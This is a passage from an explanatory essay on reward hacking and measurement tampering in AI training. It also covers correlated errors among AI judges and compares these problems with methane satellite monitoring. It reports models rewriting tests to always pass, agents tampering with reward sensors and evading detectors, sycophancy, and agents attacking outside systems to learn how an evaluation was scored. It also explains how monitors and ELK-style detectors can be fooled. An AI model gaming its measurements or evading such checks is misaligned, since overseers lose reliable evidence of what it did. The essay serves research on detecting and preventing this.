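Engineers can use the scores in reinforcement learning, or more simply in best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the language model. Both methods favour answers that people would like, but also answers that the reward model overrates, and they find more of the overrated answers the harder they optimise for the score.

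Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Like the organisers of the Arizona methane test, they needed to know the true value, but paying people to rate enough answers was too expensive. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. When they optimised answers for a proxy's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

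For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and picking from more than that would make the chosen answers worse.

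Ordinary random noise can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above average are then, on average, 2 points above average in true quality. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. For quality to fall, at least some of the reward model's errors must be of another kind, such as giving higher scores for a feature that makes answers worse when there is too much of it.

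More human comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the engineer allows (d² in the formula above). Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more true gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ignoring constant factors, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 25% (√(12.6 ÷ 8.0) ≈ 1.25).

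### Five reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. In the simplest version, engineers train several models on the same human comparisons but with different random seeds, so that each starts from slightly different values and goes through the data in a different order. They then combine the scores into one number and train the language model to increase it.

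Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways of combining the scores. They took the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ × variance

With three models and λ = 0.5, three hypothetical answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Individual scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
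|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor, but one model overrates it | 9, 1, 2 | 4 | 1 | −2.3 |
| Poor, but all three overrate it | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The disagreement penalty, like the minimum, rejects the answer that only one model overrates. No rule rejects the answer that all three overrate.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, treating a gold model's scores as the truth. In some experiments they also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters disagree about that often. In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% with the mislabelled data. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its members prevented overoptimisation entirely, but using the mean score did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning,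 the first two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it matters how different the reward models are. Engineers first train a language model on a large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then fine-tune it for a task. The researchers pretrained a model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text used. They then fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

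All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Combining models from different runs gave better results in one summarisation task. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the original model's in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble from one pretraining run did, and 90% when the ensemble's members came from different runs.

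### What all five models got wrong

Even the more diverse ensembles missed some problems. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to be wrong. The members of each ensemble all scored these changes as improvements.

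A disagreement penalty can't help in such cases. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline answers similar to those in their training data. Optimisation can push the language model towards very different answers, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so they may agree most on the answers least like their training data.

Coste and colleagues may have got better results partly because they treated their gold model's preferences as correct by definition. If that model favored long answers, long answers counted as good. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and inspected the answers. They also used two automatic evaluators, a large reward model trained on the same human data as the ensembles and a general language model that had not been trained on those data. The general model detected more reward hacking.

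A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is much like a second satellite of the same design. Averaging the two reduces random errors, but if the people who made the comparisons slightly preferred longer answers, both models will learn that preference, just as a second TROPOMI would repeat the first one's errors over snow. Pretraining the second model separately makes it differ more from the first, but it still learns from the same comparisons.

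The satellite comparison understates the danger of shared blind spots in one respect. The cloud over Indonesia doesn't thicken when a mine emits more methane, so it hides a roughly stable share of emissions. But training rewards a model for exploiting blind spots, so the model learns to exploit them repeatedly. The farmers in Punjab who began burning after the satellites had passed are a closer parallel to this behavior.

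### Do judges from different companies make different mistakes?

Engineers increasingly use a general language model to judge answers instead of a special reward model. A panel of judges from several companies looks more like a group of different satellites, since the companies use different data and methods. Two studies from 2025 tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes.

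*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13%. Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, and people would choose it too. Whatever the reason, a judge that chooses the same wrong option as the model it is judging will mark that answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

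Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.)

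Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that their mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more to this similarity than a shared company did on Helm, but less on HuggingFace.

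Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, using pairs with known labels. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one judge was wrong, any given other judge was also wrong about 60% of the time. An engineer who accepts a verdict only when two of these judges agree will therefore accept a wrong one on nearly 5% of all pairs. The rate would be 8% with one judge and 0.6% with two judges whose errors were independent.

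Wrong labels may account for part of this correlation, because good judges will all appear to make the same mistake when a label is wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges erred independently on 5% of pairs, their apparent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. That is less reassuring for the three strong judges, because the weaker ones were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few wrong labels would have little effect on their correlation.

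### How many judges is a panel worth?

A common way to express shared errors is to convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families judging whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, applied it to 21 combinations of models and prompts.

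| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges, from five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding judges to Kohli's panel could not raise the effective number of judges above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, if the new ones were as similar as the old. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

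Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, but people disagreed a lot on a third of the items. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be readings that the models share and most people don't. Human annotators also share errors, but less than the models do. A comparable calculation gives the annotators an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8.

The effective number measures how much the votes vary independently, not how accurate the panel will be. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible 0.2 points on one dataset, while the panel in *SynthAVE* beat all its members. An engineer who already knows which judge is best may gain nothing by adding worse ones, so a panel is more useful when nobody knows which judge to trust.

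### Judges that share a rubric

AI judges are easier to fool once a system trains on their verdicts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that language models that judge school maths without examples or special training are easy to exploit through reinforcement learning. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt about some kind of answer, the trained model can learn to refuse to give such answers, and that using a jury of several judges does not remove the problem.

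A stronger judge is exploited much less. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. For each question, the judge had a rubric listing criteria, such as facts that a good answer should mention, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the judge considered met. At regular points in training, a panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

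The researchers then had the same panel compare the trained model with the original, first with the rubric and then without it. When the model had been trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred it on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised mistakes or unwanted content.

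The judges' verdict without the rubric isn't ground truth either. But Goel and colleagues note that language-model judges often favour long answers, and here they preferred the original model's shorter ones, so the preference is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the judges.

In this case the shared error was in the rubric. Judges from more companies would have repeated it, much as satellite teams that start from the same inventory confirm one another's figures. The researchers found the error by asking the same judges a different question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each training step on a random selection of the criteria, which may stop a system from relying too heavily on any one of them. But random selection can't add a penalty for padding if the full rubric lacks one.

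### Combining different kinds of signal

If shared data and shared questions cause shared errors, adding a different kind of signal should help more than adding another similar one. No published experiment seems to test this directly by adding either a similar or a different signal, of equal accuracy and cost, to the same training run. The closest evidence comes from systems that combine tests, judges and records of behaviour.

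Tests and judges tend to make different errors. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared several ways of marking maths answers. A strict program rejected correct answers over small formatting differences, while OpenAI's o3 accepted a set of solutions that was only partly correct. The paper's combined reward uses the program for the basic verdict and a model's scores to grade harder cases. In software, tests miss whatever they don't cover, while the scores of models that read the code without running it can depend on its style, according to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026). *SWE-RM* (2025) adds such a model's scores to test results during training because tests alone give noisy and infrequent feedback.

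The largest reported fall in gaming comes from Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*. They trained a coding model on software tests, and in a second run added a monitor that read the record of commands, file edits and web visits. The monitor reduced the reward when the model took a shortcut such as looking up the published fix. The averages over three benchmarks were:

| Share of tasks | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
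|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests after a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total follows from the other two rows but isn't in the paper. An engineer who saw only the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The same monitor changed the reward and then counted the shortcuts, which weakens this evidence. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, solutions that used it would appear in the second row as honest successes. To reduce this risk, the team regularly had another AI agent read new records and add unfamiliar shortcuts to the monitor's list. Still, the increase in unflagged passes is large enough that only a lot of undetected cheating could explain all of it.

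The same team found that the kind of evidence a judge is given can matter more than the number of judges. Judges that scored web pages from their code and screenshots led the model to write longer and longer code. A judge that scored recordings of a program clicking through the page in a real browser didn't have this effect and led to better test scores. When the team used this judge to select training examples for another model, that model's score on a benchmark with human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Those evaluations are separate from the judge, so they are better evidence of real improvement than the judge's own scores.

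A different signal can also be too inaccurate to help. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five small open models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the strong judges' errors. The effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves. On a harder set of safety questions, where the strong judges had a smaller lead, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

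Even a mixed reward can have a part that is easy to exploit. *Gaia2* (2026) describes training an AI agent with a reward that included a language-model judge. In some search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge to pass it wrongly. The researchers added a check on the output's style, and this kind of gaming stopped.

How engineers combine the signals matters too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings came from a different source and were often useful, but they could favor flattery because people tend to like it.

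A weighted average lets a high user rating make up for a lower main score. Suppose flattery lowers the main score by 1 point and raises the user rating by 2. If the user rating has a weight of 30% and the main score 70%, flattery changes the total by −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, so training will slightly discourage it. If the user rating's weight rises to 40%, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training will encourage it. If the user rating counted only after an answer reached a minimum main score, a high rating could not make up for a main score below that minimum.

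## Can tampering be detected when an AI can alter all its measurements?

Tampering can sometimes be detected, but the known methods work only if there are limits on what the AI can alter or how skilfully it does so. The judges in the previous section could be wrong, but the system in training could not change their verdicts. An agent that works on a computer may be able to change its own scores, for instance by editing the tests that grade its code. Researchers have tried to keep such tampering from being rewarded and to detect it.

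### A reward visible from only one place

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns what a situation, or state, is worth by entering it and reading the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when some of these readings are false. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. In another, a real agent trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

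If nothing limits how the readings can be false, no agent can learn the true rewards. Imagine a world with true rewards between 0 and 1, and a second world where each reward is flipped, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. Some pattern of errors will give both worlds exactly the same readings. The agent can't tell them apart, so it behaves identically in both, and whatever earns a lot of true reward in one earns little in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

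Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen, the hall or the shower. Only being in the kitchen is worth anything, so the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The designers know that at most one of the three places gives false readings. The robot reads 1 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall and 1 in the shower. From these readings alone, any one of the three could be false, or all could be correct, so four different sets of true rewards are possible. Further visits will only repeat the same readings. Each place is the only source of information about its own reward, so nothing contradicts an inflated reading.

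Now suppose that in each place the robot also receives reports about the other two, perhaps from a person who has evaluated them:

| Where the robot is | Report on the kitchen | Report on the hall | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower (false reports) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As with hostile sensors, the majority report is guaranteed to give the true reward for each state if at most q places give false reports and more than 2q places report on each state. A single place is enough if the designers know it is safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot. The agent must then maximise the rewards inferred from these reports rather than the raw readings.

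Some sources of reports meet these conditions better than others. An agent that learns by watching a person act mostly finds out about states a few steps away. Everitt and colleagues expect careful human evaluations to do better, because they can describe a distant state while the agent is in a safe one.

The theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. This holds for a short circuit in the shower, but not when an agent alters its own receiver. The agent then gets false reports everywhere, so adding more places will not help.

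Everitt and colleagues also suggest a precaution that needs no extra reports. The agent can choose at random among many states with high readings instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states give false readings, good states are plentiful, and the agent can stay in any state it likes, it loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward. An agent that always chose the highest reading could lose almost all of it, because that reading may well be false.

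### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Another approach is to assume that the agent can influence all its feedback and try to ensure that it gains nothing by doing so. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from a supervisor who scores each action by its overall value, including its later consequences. The agent maximises only the score for its next action, so it has no reason to spend several steps preparing to tamper, but it will still tamper if one action is enough.

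To deal with that, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, the probabilities it assigns to each action. It takes one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then changes the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 points to the next recorded score, whichever action that score is for. The agent currently works half the time and tampers the other half.

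| | Work | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's true score | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded score if the agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| Average recorded score if it asks about a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

With separate draws, half of the questions about each action gain 10 points. Both averages therefore rise by 5, and work correctly stays ahead by 1 point.

The same argument holds for any number of actions. Let g be the change in the policy that makes the queried action more likely. Because the tampering bonus is independent of the question:

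average update = average of (true score × g) + (average bonus) × (average of g)

Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, and these changes average to zero across the policy's own choices. The second term therefore disappears, and on average the agent learns as if nobody had tampered.

This depends on the bonus being the same for every question. If tampering replaces all scores with a constant, the scores provide no information. If it adds 10 points only to questions about tampering, in the example tampering averages 5 points and work averages 1, so training will encourage tampering. But if the agent tampers only 5% of the time, tampering averages 0.5 points and training will still discourage it. For reasons like this, Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can work under weaker assumptions, but they did not prove it.

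The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
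| Approval of the action taken (two algorithms) | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action (same two algorithms) | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| True rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental collisions. The better of the two algorithms with separate draws matched that rate, but most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval, and a smaller part came from drawing the actions separately.

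The supervisor in this experiment was a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards. The results are therefore good evidence about incentives, but they don't show whether people could give such accurate scores. People may find it especially hard to judge an action that never happened. Later, *MONA* (2025) also trained an agent on approval of its next action alone, to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. The eventual success of a hack then can't reinforce the steps that prepared for it.

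Uesato and colleagues also tried to punish tampering directly. They trained a detector on labelled examples, and it caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But when they trained a new agent with the detector's output as a penalty, that agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. A detector's accuracy on existing examples may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance once an agent trains against it.

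### Four benchmarks for detecting tampering

Labelled examples of tampering are also hard to get if people can't recognise it. Roger and colleagues built benchmarks for detecting tampering without such examples. Each example in the benchmarks has several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. In the trusted set, the examples are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements are correct. In the untrusted set, all the measurements are sometimes positive even though the outcome is bad. The detector has to separate these "fake positives" from real positives without seeing the true outcome of any untrusted example.

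| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | Trusted share of training data | Fake positives per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A "diamond" is still in a list after a short program runs | Shine, hardness and a printout of the list | 20% | 25 |
| Stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | 11% | 81 |
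| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewritten version should have if it does | 25% | 10 |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Five to ten test cases | 10% | 12.5 |

In one diamond example, the program replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness and changes the functions that report the list's shine and contents, so all three measurements are positive. The function dataset has a milder example, in which a program that should add two numbers instead doubles the first one, and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The tests are unaltered, so this dataset is as much about poor test coverage as about tampering.

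Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. To predict a printout correctly, the model may need to determine both whether the diamond is there and whether the program has changed the printing function. If so, its internal activity would contain this information, and a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, might be able to extract it.

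The most successful method trains the probe to separate examples whose measurements disagree from trusted ones. If the shine and hardness readings are positive but the printout shows no diamond, something has probably interfered with the readings. The researchers hope the probe will also recognise successful tampering, where all the measurements agree, because the model's internal activity is similar in both cases.

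They tried three other methods that use the trusted set differently:

- A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives look less like the trusted examples than real positives do.
- Concept erasure removes the part of the internal activity that shows whether all the measurements are positive, and then trains a probe on the trusted set.
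- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted examples where they are. The model then has no chance to learn that successful tampering counts as a positive.

The score for each method is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the diamond dataset, the disagreement probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues say in one passage that these results almost match those of a probe trained on the true answers, but in another that they are not close.

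These scores could still be useful. When the researchers set a threshold meant to let through 5% of fake positives, the disagreement probe let through 3.8%. In the untrusted set of the diamond training data, a fifth of the apparent successes are fake. Assuming the probe also accepted 80% of the real ones, about 1.2% of the successes it accepted would be fake.

Results on the other datasets were worse. The disagreement probe was the best method on the stories and the text properties, but it fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method beat simple baselines such as training on the trusted set alone. Disagreement is weak evidence there because a program with an ordinary bug will often pass some tests and fail others. The model also predicted the test results poorly.

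The disagreement method needs examples of tampering that partly fails. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will conflict, but if it hacks both well, there will be no conflict to detect. An AI under training has a reason to avoid conflicting measurements, so it may produce very few of the examples the probe learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering on purpose, since this should be easier than faking every measurement at once.

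The examples were also fixed in advance, and no system had trained to avoid detection. The apple-collecting agent shows how much this can matter.

### Results since 2023

Current language models will tamper with tests if training gives them the opportunity. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that could rewrite the function that tested its code, and learned during training to replace the checks with print statements that always pass. The paper points out that removing this permission would usually be simpler than correcting the model's internal activity. That is good advice when engineers know which files matter, but an agent with wider access may find another way to tamper. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked another company's systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent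 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises an inquiry published by METR.

Newer detectors also use a model's internals. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calculates how training on a piece of reasoning would change the model's parameters, and uses the direction of that change as a fingerprint. On maths, code and logic tasks, it detected reward hacking over 25% better, in relative terms, than other methods, including some that read the model's written reasoning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking often appear in a model's internal activity before they appear in its final output. That study used one benchmark and a few models.

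The measurements in the trusted set are always correct, so "the diamond is present" and "the measurements are positive" fit its labels equally well. To address this, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, 2025) have the model learn a set of concepts that fit the data instead of just one. They have tried this on the tampering benchmarks.

It is hard to say how much detection has improved, because these studies mostly use different tests. The 2023 benchmarks haven't become a common standard. In the comments on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post that accompanies the paper, a reader who had used the benchmarks counted only two citations and regretted that so few people had adopted them.

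The same reader doubted that engineers could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. Roger and colleagues are more optimistic. Their example is an AI that runs a power plant, where the worst everyday failures, such as not generating electricity, are concrete and quick to measure. They concede that research is harder, because people may be unable to judge an intermediate result even when no instrument has been tampered with. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many valuable tasks resemble running a power plant.

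### Would another sensor help?

An obvious response to an AI that can deceive three cameras is to install a fourth. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, have examined this idea as part of a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a version in which a diamond sits in a vault and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. To predict well, the model must account for any tampering with the cameras, so its internal activity may contain the information that the diamond is gone even when every picture shows it in place.

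Engineers could train another model, a reporter, to read this activity and answer the question "Is the diamond there?" But they can label a training example only if people can work out the answer. A reporter that gives the true answer would fit all the labels, and so would one that predicts what a person would conclude from the cameras. Their answers would differ only when the camera footage is misleading, and the engineers have no correct labels for those cases.

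The engineers could hide an extra camera, leave its pictures out of the predictor's training, and show them to the people who write the labels. This would expose tampering that deceives only the original cameras. However, ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that the reporter can learn to predict the hidden camera's pictures too, and then answer as a person who had seen all the pictures would. This may take little extra computation, since a model that can work out what is happening in the room can usually work out how it would look from another corner, and it doesn't need to know exactly where the camera is. The engineers would then have the same problem with any tampering that deceives all four cameras.

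They could instead install sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description, and use it to predict the readings of many sensors they never built. But the training data cover only real sensors, so predictions for imaginary ones may be unreliable. If the AI seeks out and tampers with every sensor, the model may also correctly predict a false reading for an imaginary sensor, because the AI would tamper with that sensor too if it existed.

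A later experiment, such as X-raying the vault, faces similar problems. The AI may have tampered with the equipment, and if another AI designs the experiment, the experiment could create fake signs of tampering. ARC considers a rule that treats a room as suspicious if a short series of actions would reveal tampering. In its example, undoing the deception takes N steps if the AI spent 10N + 100 steps on it. If the AI spent 200 steps, undoing it takes 10. If the AI spent 1,100, undoing it takes 100, and if staging fake evidence in an untouched room takes fewer steps than that, the most thoroughly altered room would look the safest.

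ARC claims only that these failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Some of its examples are extreme, such as an army of tiny machines that replaces everything in the room with convincing copies. For less capable systems, an extra sensor may be very useful, especially if it measures something different. *Some hacky ELK ideas* suggests that held-out data work best when they are of a whole kind that the system otherwise ignores, and when faking them requires separate work. A scale under the diamond would meet this condition better than a fourth camera, because altering a video doesn't change the weight on the scale. (A rock of the right weight would still deceive it.)

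No arrangement of sensors removes the worst case, in which the AI can predict and manipulate every sensor's reading. When ARC invited solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it said it could still describe a way for every training strategy it had considered to fail. One alternative is to examine how the predictor reaches its answer. If it normally predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there, engineers could flag cases where it predicts the same picture for an unusual reason.

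Early tests of this idea gave fragile results. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports experiments with language models trained to behave differently in two contexts, where a detector had to identify the change from the models' internal activity. When the researchers replaced Mistral 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, a base model of similar size, detection became much worse on tasks other than arithmetic. Llama had learned the unusual behaviour, but its internal activity differed less between the two contexts. Engineers using such a detector would have to retest it on each new model with known examples of tampering.

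## Should a second measurement set the reward or be kept for audits?

When a regulator or engineer uses a good second measurement to set fines or training rewards, the measured party gains by influencing it, as Punjab's farmers did when they began burning after the satellites had passed. But the measured party can ignore the measurement if nothing depends on it. A middle course is to keep it for audits, which are separate checks on some cases. Audits lead to action when they find a problem but don't count toward the everyday score.

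### Alerts that recipients can ignore

The UN's Methane Alert and Response System uses satellite images to warn governments and companies about very large methane leaks. Global Issues reports that by July 2026 the system had issued more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries, and only 13% were getting any response. Colman and colleagues put the rate for 2025 at 12%.

Far fewer alerts have led to a confirmed repair. *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reports that the UN had verified fixes at 46 major sources in 13 countries by November 2026, five of them since June. Dividing 46 by the 5,000 alerts gives a success rate below 1%, which is probably too low because one leak can set off several alerts and some companies may fix leaks without telling anyone. But one alert led Algeria to stop a leak that had lasted for decades, with a yearly climate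 benefit comparable to taking half a million cars off the road.

Ten countries respond to at least 80% of their satellite alerts about methane leaks, and the UN wants to help others reach that rate by 2030. Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) explains that the aim is for someone to investigate the cause of each leak and start dealing with it. Both groups of countries get their alerts from the same system, so better satellites would probably do little to make the countries that don't respond start responding.

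American companies have been somewhat more responsive. In 2026, Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices to companies with very large leaks in 13 states, and about half replied. Its chief executive, Riley Duren, told Colman and colleagues that states differ in the rewards and penalties they use to get companies to fix leaks, and that many lack staff. California is the only state that uses satellite data to enforce methane rules.

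### Where the American and European rules stand

In the United States, EPA's Super Emitter Program would make such warnings harder to ignore by requiring companies to respond when certified outside groups report a suspected large leak. The Trump administration had already delayed the programme until 2027 when EPA announced in early October 2026 that it would propose scrapping it, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls on Oil and Gas* (2026).

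EPA published the proposal on 27 October. President Trump said that day that he was "officially terminating" the methane regulations, but the agency must still take public comments for at least 48 days after formal publication, so it can't finish before mid-December. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives three reasons for ending the programme: legal concerns, doubts about whether it is needed, and other practices that already give operators timely information about large leaks. The last reason is hard for outsiders to assess, because a company that doesn't answer Carbon Mapper may have found and fixed the leak itself, or may have done nothing.

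EPA also expects the proposal to save $45 billion and increase oil and gas production, which it says will lower energy prices. Offshore Engineer, which carried a Reuters report, attributes savings of $45 billion a year to the end of the Super Emitter Program alone. EPA's document gives the figure for the whole proposal, which also changes the standards for small wells and flares. The document doesn't call the figure annual or give a separate saving for the programme.

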